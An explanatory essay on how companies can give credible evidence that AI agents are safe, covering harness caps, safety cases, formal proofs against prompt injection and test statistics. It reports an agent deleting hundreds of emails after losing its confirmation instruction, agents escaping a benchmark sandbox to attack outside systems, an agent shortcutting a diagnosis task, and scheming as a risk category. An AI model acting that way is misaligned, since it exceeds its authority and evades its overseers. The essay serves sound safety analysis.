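# Proving that an AI agent is safe, and what makes the evidence credible

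## What it means to prove an AI agent safe

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on other systems. It can send an email, change a customer's record or pay a refund, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for a person to use. Companies that sell or run agents therefore face growing demand for evidence that the agents will not do damage with the authority they are given. Some people predict that the companies able to demonstrate safety will win in agentic AI.

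Aaraj (2026) gives the fullest version of that prediction in *Technology Innovation Institute*, a commentary for Fortune magazine named after the research institute she heads. She expects the systems that "earn the deepest place in enterprise operations" to be the ones that can show they acted within bounds. The consultant Rich Isenberg came close to the same view in McKinsey's podcast episode *Trust in the age of agents*. He said the differentiator will be who governs the technology best, and that good governance means "being able to prove control". *In the era of Agentic AI, trust becomes the new competitive edge*, an article by the IT services company NTT DATA, forecasts that markets will increasingly reward organisations that demonstrate the reliability of their autonomous systems.

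Others make a looser claim about trust. Jeetu Patel, president of the network and security company Cisco, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that "trusted delegation", as opposed to mere delegation, separates market leadership from bankruptcy. Gentile's *Trust Is the New Intelligence*, a marketing piece from the software company Salesforce, ties the phrase "winners of the agentic era" to ethical AI. Manu Kumar Jain, who heads the Indian arm of the technology group G42, speaks as a user in NDTV Profit's *Trust, Not Benchmarks, Will Decide Race*. He uses four or five leading agents but has given none of them access to his main email account, credit card or payment app.

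Most of these speakers sell something that would become more valuable if the prediction came true, and Aaraj's field is the cryptography and trusted hardware she recommends. That doesn't make them wrong, but neither Aaraj nor Isenberg names a supplier that won business by demonstrating safety.

The prediction also makes two separate claims, that a company can demonstrate an agent's safety and that the market will reward it for doing so. Even if safety can be demonstrated, buyers might still choose by price and capability. Or they might pay for a reassuring badge that has little to do with how the agent behaves. Testing the claim about rewards requires evidence about what buyers do and what sellers disclose. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of deployed agents, covers some of the disclosure. The claim about demonstration comes first, because the market can't reward a demonstration that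 companies are unable to give.

### Why the model is only part of the agent

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more it can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. In one example of what can go wrong, a user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

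If a chatbot had recommended the flight, the user would have ignored it and lost nothing, even though the error in reasoning would be the same. *You cannot send an AI agent to jail* (Sadki, 2026) reports that the head of AI research at the investment company Vanguard made this distinction at a Berkeley conference in August 2026, calling a model that invents a recommendation a nuisance and an agent that acts on it a liability. Chatbots can create liability too, because people sometimes act on their wrong answers. *AI Agent Safety and Governance* (FireCompass, 2026), a report on a meeting of security executives, includes the case of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. But when an agent acts on its own mistake, there is no person in between who might have caught it.

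Shavit and colleagues then ask who could have prevented the ticket purchase. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The other remedies would not have changed the model. The company that deployed the agent could have blocked purchases made without explicit approval, the user could have kept the authority to buy, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

The approval step belongs to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it information, carries out its tool calls and enforces its permissions. In Computer Weekly's *Building security and trust in AI agents* (2025), Royal Hansen, who leads security engineering at Google, compares the harness to the hard limit on a credit card, which blocks transactions above a set value or volume whatever the cardholder intends.

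Whether a safeguard works can depend on where it is placed, as a case from February 2026 shows. Song and White, in *Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI*, recount that Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, set an agent to manage her inbox with the instruction "confirm before acting". As the agent worked through the messages, it reached the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. The software compacted the earlier text to make room, and the instruction was lost. The agent deleted hundreds of emails in minutes, while Yue sent "STOP" commands from her phone to no effect. Her safeguard failed because it was only a sentence in the model's input, which the software could remove. A harness that withheld the delete tool until she pressed a button would still have worked after the model lost the instruction.

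So evidence about safety applies to a specific configuration, which is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and harness. A safety score for the model alone covers only the first of these.

### Three meanings of "proof"

Suppose a shop has an agent that reads customers' complaints and pays refunds. If the shop says it has proved the agent safe, it could mean any of three quite different things.

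The shop might have a strict proof, a mathematical demonstration that a property holds in every case covered by its assumptions. Suppose the harness refuses any refund above a fixed limit. The shop can then prove that no single payment exceeds the limit, whatever a customer writes, assuming that every payment passes through this check and that the code runs as written. The proof does not show whether a refund within the limit goes to someone who is owed it.

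It might have statistical support for a failure rate. The shop runs the agent many times, counts the wrong refunds and estimates how often they are likely to occur. Failures remain possible, and the estimate has a margin of uncertainty and holds only to the extent that the trials resemble real use.

Proving an agent safe can also mean giving an argument good enough to justify a decision about whether to switch it on, and with what authority. Engineers call the written form of such an argument a safety case. It can include strict proofs, failure rates and other facts, such as how quickly staff can reverse a payment. The argument must be stronger when an error would do more harm. For example, a shop can recover a mistaken refund more easily than a company can restore a production database that an agent has wiped.

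By proof, courts, regulators and buyers usually mean an argument good enough to base a decision on. Civil courts in common-law countries ask what is more likely than not, and in the Air Canada case the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care. Regulations differ by region, but Isenberg says they share the core requirements of sorting uses by risk, proving that controls are enforced, and producing the evidence automatically. He advises company boards to ask their managers five questions. Is there a complete inventory of agents and their owners? How does autonomy vary with risk? Do agents have verified identities and the least access they need? Can the company reconstruct decisions from end to end? Is there a real plan for undoing damage?

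These are good questions, but they don't cover how often the agent makes mistakes within its limits. A company could answer all five well even if its agent paid one refund in twenty to the wrong person. "Proving control" means showing that the company can see, limit and reverse what the agent does.

Something similar holds for the "verifiable proof" that Aaraj wants. It would establish that a particular agent version ran in an approved environment, used only authorised data and tools, and enforced the required policies. An agent could meet all these conditions and still issue a mistaken refund to a real customer, provided the refund was below the limit and passed every required check. Her proposal would usefully give an auditor solid grounds for trusting the record of what happened, but much weaker grounds for believing that the agent did the right thing.

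### What makes evidence credible

The person who has to decide usually receives four kinds of material. Logs record each action the agent took. Test results describe how a configuration behaved on tasks chosen beforehand. Certificates are statements by an outside body that it has checked a product or a company against stated criteria. Incident records list harms and near misses from real use.

People in the trade disagree about which deserves the most weight. In Global Security Mag's *Pacing AI innovation?*, Eric Capuano, who directs security operations at Black Hills Information Security, argues that evaluation before deployment shows only what a model does in a lab, and that defenders learned to handle ransomware from write-ups of incidents. A ranking by kind is less useful, though, than asking the same four questions of each item:

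- Would it look different if the agent were unsafe?
- Does it concern this configuration and this use?
- Could the interested party have selected, altered or withheld it?
- Is it still current?

**Would the evidence look different if the agent were unsafe?** Passing a test is stronger evidence of safety when fewer unsafe agents pass it. Suppose a buyer thinks an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the agent passes a test that 95% of safe agents pass. If 80% of unsafe agents also pass, then out of 100 safe agents and 100 unsafe ones, 175 pass, and 95 of those are safe. The probability that this agent is safe rises from 50% to about 54%. If only 5% of unsafe agents pass, then 100 agents pass, 95 of them safe, and the probability rises to 95%.

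The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which takes a simple form when the buyer works in odds:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × (share of safe agents that pass ÷ share of unsafe agents that pass)

The fraction is about 1.19 for the weak test and 19 for the strong one. Safe agents pass both tests equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often unsafe agents pass. The result also depends on what the buyer believed before the test. A buyer who thought that only one agent in ten was safe would be about 68% confident in an agent that passed the strong test. It would take about seventeen passes on weak tests to match one pass on the strong test, and only if the passes were independent. They rarely are, because similar tests often miss the same flaws.

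Weak tests of this kind are easy to find in practice. Sadki reports that at the Berkeley conference, Rahul Krishna of IBM described an experiment on whether agents could move business software to a new platform without changing its behaviour. Experts migrated 38 applications by hand for comparison. Only 2% to 14% of the agents' migrations behaved exactly like the original, but the code often compiled (the machine accepted it as a valid program), which gave the team a false impression of success.

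In a subtler case, an agent from Emily Zhu's team at the data company Scale AI was supposed to identify acute kidney failure from laboratory measurements of creatinine, but it took the diagnosis from the clinicians' notes instead. When the notes are right, the agent's accuracy score is the same either way, but a log of which fields it opened shows which source it used.

No one gives the buyer the pass rate for unsafe agents. A tester can estimate it by building unsafe agents, for instance by deliberately removing a safeguard, and counting how many still pass.

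**Does the evidence concern this configuration and this use?** Ayush Agarwal of Uber told the same conference about a ride-booking agent that scored above 95% on stored test cases. In production, while a customer was booking a ride to San Francisco airport, somebody in the background said "I want pizza", and the agent began rerouting the customer to the nearest pizza place. The score was presumably accurate for the stored cases, but it didn't measure how the agent handles background noise.

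Long tasks cause the same problem. Jialiang Wan of the software company Postman reported that most models score 88% to 97% on single calls to another program, but 44% to 73% on long chains of dependent calls. Vanguard's speaker calculated that an agent with 95% accuracy per step has just under a 60% chance of getting ten steps in a row right (0.95^10). This assumes that errors are independent and that no one catches them along the way. A buyer who wants an agent for ten-step jobs should therefore heavily discount scores from one-step tests.

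**Could the interested party have selected, altered or withheld it?** Selection alone can greatly weaken the evidence from a good test. Suppose a vendor with an unsafe agent can take the strong test twenty times, with an independent 5% chance of passing each time, and publish only a pass. The vendor will have a pass to publish about 64% of the time. A vendor with a safe agent will almost certainly have one too, so a buyer who started from even odds and sees a published pass should be only about 61% confident that the agent is safe, instead of 95%. The vendor hasn't falsified anything, but the buyer doesn't know about the failed attempts.

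Aaraj's complaint that logs are often partial, scattered or impossible to validate on their own reflects a worry that they could be altered. The company could tamper with them, but so could the agent if it can write to the records of its own conduct, so those records need protection from the agent too. Dawn Song of Berkeley told the conference that agents under evaluation on a cybersecurity benchmark had escaped their isolated environment and attacked outside infrastructure, and that the evaluation infrastructure is now part of what an agent can attack.

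In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues that AI laboratories' voluntary commitments are a start, but that real safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight. An outsider's check helps only to the extent that the outsider chooses what to examine and can report what it finds.

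**Is it still current?** A new frontier model arrives about every six to eight weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* (2026), and each replacement creates a configuration that the old tests didn't cover. The way an agent is used can also change while the software stays the same, which is why Agarwal asks his teams whether their test data is already five months old. Pierguido Iezzi, a cybersecurity director interviewed by Help Net Security, suggests two easy habits, fixing the model version and keeping a dated log of every approved change, including edits to the agent's instructions. If the agent's behaviour drifts while the log shows no change, he would have a person investigate.

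## Writing the safety claim and proving the part that can be proved

No observation could contradict the sentence "our agent is safe". If the shop's refund agent pays a customer who was owed nothing, the shop can reply that the sum was small, that the customer lied, or that the agent was running on an older model that day. A safety claim rules out these replies by specifying a configuration, a use, a harm, a rate and a period, so that everyone knows beforehand what would count against it.

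Suppose the shop's agent handles 20,000 refund requests a month. A separate program, the payment service, moves the money and rejects any payment that is above $200 or would take the day's total above $20,000. The shop claims that over the next three months, fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests will end in a payment that its refund policy forbids.

| Part of the claim | What the shop writes | What stays open if the shop leaves it out |
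|---|---|---|
| Configuration | This model version, with these instructions, tools, permissions, memory and harness | Do last month's tests still count after a model update? |
| Use | Refund requests from the shop's own customers | Does the claim also cover exchanges and complaints about staff? |
| Harm | A payment that the written refund policy forbids | Is a refund to a convincing liar a failure? |
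| Rate | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests | How many failures are too many, and out of what? |
| Period | The next three months | When does the claim run out? |

Defining the harm takes the most care. The shop would like to promise that no money goes to people who don't deserve it, but often only the customer knows whether the lamp was broken on arrival. A clerk can check from the order record whether the written policy forbids a payment, so the shop can test the narrower claim that the agent makes no forbidden payments. Under that claim, it isn't a failure if the agent pays a liar who meets every written condition, wrongly refuses a refund, or sends a home address to a stranger. If the shop cares about those cases, it has to write a separate claim for each.

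A rate also needs a denominator. The shop counts per request and receives 60,000 requests in three months, so a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce six forbidden payments on average. The number would vary, and if the errors are independent, about one three-month period in 23 would have more than ten. The shop could instead promise less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of any forbidden payment in the three months. The two promises look almost identical, but the second requires a rate of about 1 in 600 million per request.

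### A cap that holds whatever the agent does

The daily cap limits the agent's wrongful payments to $20,000 a day, or $1.8 million over 90 days. If the claimed rate holds, the shop should expect at most six forbidden payments of at most $200 each, or $1,200 in total. The shop can strictly prove the $1.8 million limit, given some assumptions about its software. To support the $1,200 figure, it needs evidence about how the agent behaves, because the caps alone would allow 9,000 forbidden payments of $200, or 15% of all requests.

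The proof is short. Call the total paid so far today S. When the agent requests a payment of *a* dollars, the service pays only if

*a* ≤ 200 and S + *a* ≤ 20,000

and then raises S to S + *a*. At the start of the day S is zero. If S is at or below 20,000 when a request arrives, it is still at or below 20,000 afterwards. Either the service refuses, and S hasn't changed, or it pays, having just checked the new total. The same goes for the next request and the one after it, so no sequence of requests, however long or strange, can push a day's payments above $20,000. Programmers call a condition that survives every step an invariant.

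This argument assumes nothing about the model, so the limit holds whether the model is capable, confused or controlled by a fraudster. Proofs about the harness are attractive mainly because nobody has to understand the model to believe them.

The proof depends on the software around the model. Every refund must pass through the payment service, and the agent must be unable to change the caps, the running total or the clock that starts a new day. The service must also finish one request before it checks the next, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If S is 19,800 and two requests for $200 arrive together, a service that checks both against the old total could pay out $20,200 that day. A reviewer who wants to challenge the $1.8 million figure is more likely to find a problem by looking for a second route to the money, such as a voucher tool that nobody thought of as a payment, than by rechecking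 the arithmetic.

Caps can also block valid refunds. The shop receives about 667 requests a day. If it owed a refund on every one, the service would start turning away customers with valid claims once the average refund exceeded $30. A cap of zero would make the proof perfect, but the agent would be useless because it couldn't issue any refunds.

### Proving rules about what outsiders can influence

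A cap limits how much the agent pays, but not who can persuade it to pay. The refund agent has to read messages from strangers, and those messages can contain instructions. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows such instructions as though they came from its owner. Tests against known attacks give limited assurance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

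Dongol instead proves properties of the agent's structure, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The classical property to aim for is noninterference, which requires that an outside observer see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the user's secrets. A useful agent fails this test because its owner wants it to reveal some private information, such as her free hours when it answers meeting requests.

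Dongol therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same permission checks, but whose model never obeys a stranger's text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. That is, if an injected instruction lets an attacker tell two values of the secret apart, some message to the reference agent must also let the attacker tell them apart. Suppose an email contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. The assistant passes, because the reference agent would send the same reply to a genuine meeting request. If the assistant also sends a private reset code, it fails, because the reference agent never sends one.

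The main positive result concerns a rule Dongol calls a fence, which withdraws the agent's web tool when the agent first reads outside text and never gives it back. In the example, Alice's agent looks up her account number, reads an email and writes her a summary. The email contains an instruction to open a web address with the account number in it, which would send the number to the attacker who runs the site. With the fence, the model can still try to open the address, but the permission check blocks the attempt.

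Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure under certain conditions. The fence must cover every tool that an injection could call. Each injected instruction must be a single call, and the model must obey on a schedule fixed in advance, so that its timing doesn't depend on the secrets. The attacker may see the content and order of the agent's outgoing messages, but must not be able to see when each one is sent.

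The fence must also come no later than the first piece of outside text. If it comes after the email, an injected call can run before the fence takes effect and send whatever the agent already had in memory.

Approvals can go wrong in a similar way. If Alice approves the next outgoing message, whatever it contains, an injected message can go out under her approval in place of hers. If she approves the exact text, only that text can go out. Likewise, a manager who signs off refunds should approve a named payee and an amount, not just "the next refund".

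Some tasks, such as paying a refund, need powerful tools after the agent has read outside text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps that text away from the component that plans the tool calls. In designs like this, a trusted planner fixes the steps before the agent reads any outside text. A second, quarantined model reads the text and can only answer questions about it. Labels record where each piece of data came from, and the harness checks them before allowing a tool call.

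For the refund agent, the plan might be to read the message, find the order, extract the customer's reason, apply the policy, and then pay or refuse. A message that demands $200 can't add a payment step to this plan. In Dongol's analysis of this pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer. For example, it could lead the quarantined model to falsely report that the lamp arrived broken, which may be enough for a fraudster to get a refund.

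Such designs can also make the agent less useful. A plan fixed in advance can't include a step that becomes obvious only when the agent reads the message, such as asking the courier about a parcel left with a neighbour. A security proof doesn't show how many tasks the agent can no longer complete as a result. A monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure by Dongol's definition, so a buyer has to measure completed tasks separately.

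These proofs cover only leaks of information. They don't cover an injection that makes the agent act without leaking anything, so they can miss a fraudulent refund, which is the shop's main worry. They also don't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, because those agents have no fixed plan to compare with.

### Why a proof does not reach "causes no harm"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to extend proof from the harness to the agent's effects on the world. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate might be a proof that covers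 all inputs, or a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Their argument against relying on tests alone is strong. Testers can miss serious flaws. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a good safety record is reliable only while conditions stay the same. A million safe miles justify some trust in a self-driving car, but human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Similarly, once word spreads that a certain story gets customers a refund, the refund agent will hear it more often.

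But proving that an agent causes no harm requires a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise, although theoretical proposals exist and engineers can sometimes define harm for a single setting. The shop did this by defining harm as payments that its policy forbids, so its claim no longer covers the liar, the wrongly refused customer or the leaked address.

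The world model has drawn the sharpest criticism. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that any such guarantee applies to a severely simplified representation of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which carried a rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no proof about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong.

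*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 is right whether the temperature is 12 or 49. The proof needs a *sound over-approximation*, a model loose enough to allow for everything that really happens. If events still depart from the model, a monitor can detect this and switch the system to a more cautious backup.

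This reply is correct but doesn't help the shop much. The argument about the caps already uses a sound over-approximation, since it allows the agent to request anything, and the figure it proves is $1.8 million. To prove a figure close to $1,200, the shop would need a much tighter model, with assumptions about what customers will write and how a neural network will read it. Nobody can confirm those assumptions by inspecting the payment code, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies whenever the proof has to cover the agent's judgement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks, given long-standing concerns about how practical the methods are for more modest software.

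Some critics make a more sweeping argument from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no single procedure can take any program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this and related results to argue that universal verification of general-purpose AI safety is impossible. The theorem rules out a universal checker but leaves room for proofs about particular programs, such as the five-line proof for the payment service. Engineers can write the critical parts of a system simply enough to make a proof feasible. For the shop, undecidability is a smaller obstacle than the lack of a good model of its customers.

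Since 2024 the work has moved towards software of that simpler kind. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, supports it through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme was originally meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had abandoned a planned round of funding for specialised AI systems because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the programme needed would arrive without its help. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

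In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Neither she nor Dalrymple attributes the change to failed proofs. Still, a firewall is much more like the payment service than the refund agent, because engineers can write down precisely what it should let through.

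Ammann also expects AI to do much of the work of finding proofs. People will then have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, which is where the shop's proof was weak too. A buyer who receives a proof from a supplier also needs to check whether it is about the system on offer.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

For whatever the proof leaves over, the shop has to argue from evidence. A safety case sets the argument out so that somebody else can attack it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the three elements of a common format. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as the shop's 1 in 10,000. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The shop's test results don't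 support its claim until somebody argues that the test requests resemble real ones and that the clerks who marked the answers applied the policy correctly. (How many test requests it would need is a question of statistics.)

A defeater is a specific reason why a step might fail. For example, the shop's staff may have made up the test requests, and staff write more politely than angry customers do. Once the defeater is written down, the shop can answer it by testing with real messages, or leave it open for whoever decides about the agent to see.

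In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out an extended version of this method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which builds robots that share a workspace with people, for instance in car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over twelve weeks, a small team played the experts who write the safety case and the manager who has to decide.

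The team's top-level claim has all five parts. The claim is that the coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The configuration is the model version, the harness and the permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it into the product until the company has repeated its checks. The target is much stricter than the shop's similar one because it applies to the whole three months rather than to each task.

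The team divided the 1 in 10,000 among the ways harm could arise. It allotted 1 in 20,000 to human malice, 1 in 40,000 to the agent's honest mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 to scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the company doesn't share. These add up to 1 in 10,000, and adding them is legitimate as long as every harmful scenario falls under at least one category. The team left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases and worked only on scheming.

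At the next level down, the team gave harm through the robots' software a limit of 1 in 40,000. That uses up the whole allowance for scheming and leaves nothing for harm to the company's own computer systems. The team acknowledges in the draft that the allocations at this level aren't set yet.

One part of the case resembles the refund caps. RobotCorp would put hard physical limits on its robots that no software could override, so a defect in the code couldn't easily injure anyone. The other controls check code before it enters the product, and for these the team had to rely on claims about how many harmful changes the checks would catch.

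The team listed 18 defeaters. One is that nobody had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how much confidence it deserved. Another is that the checks on the code may share a weakness, which would make them insufficient. The team also found that a key term in the supplier's evaluation was so vague that testers could build or interpret the tasks to suit the conclusion they wanted. Finally, employees may change their behaviour unforeseeably as they continue using the agent. The team thought no further evidence could remove this last doubt.

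Barrett and colleagues treat an open defeater as a sign that the case needs more work at that point, not that it will fail. RobotCorp's case needed a great deal more work, because the team had specified what evidence each check on the code would have to produce but had marked many of the items "To be gathered".

So the team changed the decision facing RobotCorp's head of product development from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls and the evidence. This change is the most persuasive part of the trial, because a safety case full of gaps can't justify deploying an agent but can show a manager what further work to fund. The case didn't fully justify even the funding decision, since nobody had compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity.

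### What the supplier of the model leaves out

Part of RobotCorp's difficulty came from its supplier. In other safety-critical industries, a company that buys a component also receives a safety case for it, including the conditions of use under which the case holds. Barrett and colleagues found that developers of frontier models don't make such safety cases available to their customers.

The closest argument they had was Google DeepMind's, that its model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. RobotCorp could make little use of it because it covered deployment inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. Barrett and colleagues also defined "severe harm" as more than $1 billion in damage, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. The argument had unresolved defeaters too, some of which its own authors had pointed out.

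They recommend that developers supply three things with a model: the conditions under which a safety claim holds, a description of the known ways the model fails, and evaluation results tied to an identified configuration. All three would help the refund shop. It can prove its caps without the supplier's help, but the rate of forbidden payments depends on a model that somebody else trained. Lee and colleagues add that suppliers may update a model without notice, in which case the shop can't keep its configuration fixed while it gathers evidence.

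### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Companies can also write safety cases that do nothing for safety. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, concluded that work on the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. British engineers had been using safety cases for decades by then. Feakins and colleagues date the method's formal introduction in the country's nuclear industry to 1965.

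The danger matters more as AI companies take up the method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Feakins and colleagues warn that work on safety cases for frontier AI could slide into "paper safety", where the document is used only to approve a system without real scrutiny. They mainly object that AI researchers tend to write the case at the end and argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. To argue that an aircraft is safe, aerospace engineers point to the decisions that reduced the danger at each stage of its design, as well as to the tests it completed without crashing.

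Other critics doubt the method itself. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that testing can stop once a developer has presented one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, and that this work continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers, for example, keep re-evaluating military equipment long after its release.

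This is a fair account of good practice, but it gives a buyer little help in recognising bad practice. Barrett and colleagues more practically suggest testing the person who makes the decision, partly because AI can now produce coherent-looking safety documents that nobody in the company understands. The test would check whether she can explain the case in her own words without automated help, predict what would happen to it if one item of evidence turned out to be weak, and come up with plausible defeaters herself. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether her decision depends on each item. The team wrote such tests for RobotCorp, but nobody has taken them yet.

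A buyer could ask the manager of the refund shop how many forbidden payments in the first month would make her withdraw the claim. At the claimed rate, she should expect no more than about two. If she has no number in mind, the safety case probably had little influence on her decision to switch the agent on.

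## How many test runs support how strong a claim

The shop can prove that its caps hold, but it can support its other claim, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests end in a forbidden payment, only by running the refund agent and counting forbidden payments. Suppose the shop connects the agent to a copy of the payment service that moves no money, and sends the agent test requests. A grader, either a clerk or a program, checks every payment against the refund policy and finds no violations. How strong a claim this result supports depends on how many requests the shop tested.

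Let p be the chance of a forbidden payment on any one request. A single run passes with probability 1 − p, so if the runs are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier the shop would have to be to get a clean sheet. The upper bound is the value of p at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

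upper bound ≈ 3 / n

A hundred clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a claim of below 1 in 100 requires 299 clean runs. A claim of below 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956.

If the agent fails once, the shop has to find the p at which the probability of *at most one* failure is 5%, and the requirement rises to about 47,400 runs. With two failures, it rises to about 63,000. A bound also means little without its confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact form of this calculation to software trained by trial and error, uses 90% instead of 95%. At that level, the shop would need only about 23,000 clean runs.

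The 95% means that if the agent's true failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, fewer than one in twenty tests of this length would show no failures. The probability that this agent meets the claim also depends on what the buyer believed before the test.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half what the claim allows, would complete 29,956 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. The shop must also set the number of runs before it starts. Suppose it plans 29,956 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,400. An agent that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

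### When 30,000 runs count as 2,750

Few testers have 30,000 different requests. They usually write a few hundred scenarios and run each one many times, which produces some variety because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose the shop runs 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the agent misreads a receipt with two dates in the first run, it will probably misread it again, and if it reads the receipt correctly, the next 99 runs add little evidence.

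Statisticians measure this resemblance with a within-scenario correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the runs of a scenario are unrelated and 1 if they always end the same way. They then divide the number of runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario. With 100 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 30,000 runs count as about 2,750 independent runs, and the bound is about 1 in 920.

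The formula is exact for the uncertainty of an average but only a rule of thumb when no run fails. A fuller model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution with the same correlation, gives about 1 in 2,300. Both this figure and the formula's are far from 1 in 10,000. The shop can't estimate ρ from these runs, because none of them failed and so there is no clustering to measure. It has to take a value from earlier tests in which the agent did fail, or assume a pessimistic one. In the worst case, ρ is 1, the 30,000 runs count as 300, and the bound is 1 in 100.

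Adding scenarios helps much more than repeating existing ones. With 3,000 scenarios run ten times each and the same correlation, the bound is about 1 in 5,300. Repeats are still useful for comparing two versions of an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36. It also recommends reporting how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts, a measure that suits safety better than an average does.

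A study with a large total number of runs may still provide little evidence about any one product. *ShellBench* (2026) covers 53,100 runs, but it spreads them over 59 configurations and only 100 tasks, which leaves 900 runs for each configuration, or nine per task. The combined runs do provide some evidence about agents in general. About 10% of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion failed a safety criterion.

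An imperfect grader weakens the figure further. If it catches only 80% of forbidden payments, it reports failures at a rate of 0.8p, so a clean report sets an upper bound on 0.8p, and the bound on p is a quarter higher. The shop's bound rises from 1 in 920 to about 1 in 735, which would allow up to about 82 forbidden payments over 60,000 requests, while the claim allows six.

Testers can measure how well a grader catches failures by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many it flags. A high rate of agreement with human reviewers is a poor substitute. If the agent fails once in 10,000 runs, a grader that approves every run agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.99% of the time while catching no failures.

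### Failures too rare to test for

Showing that a failure rate is very small takes an impractical number of test runs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the requirement that critical systems in airliners cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

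They imagined an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

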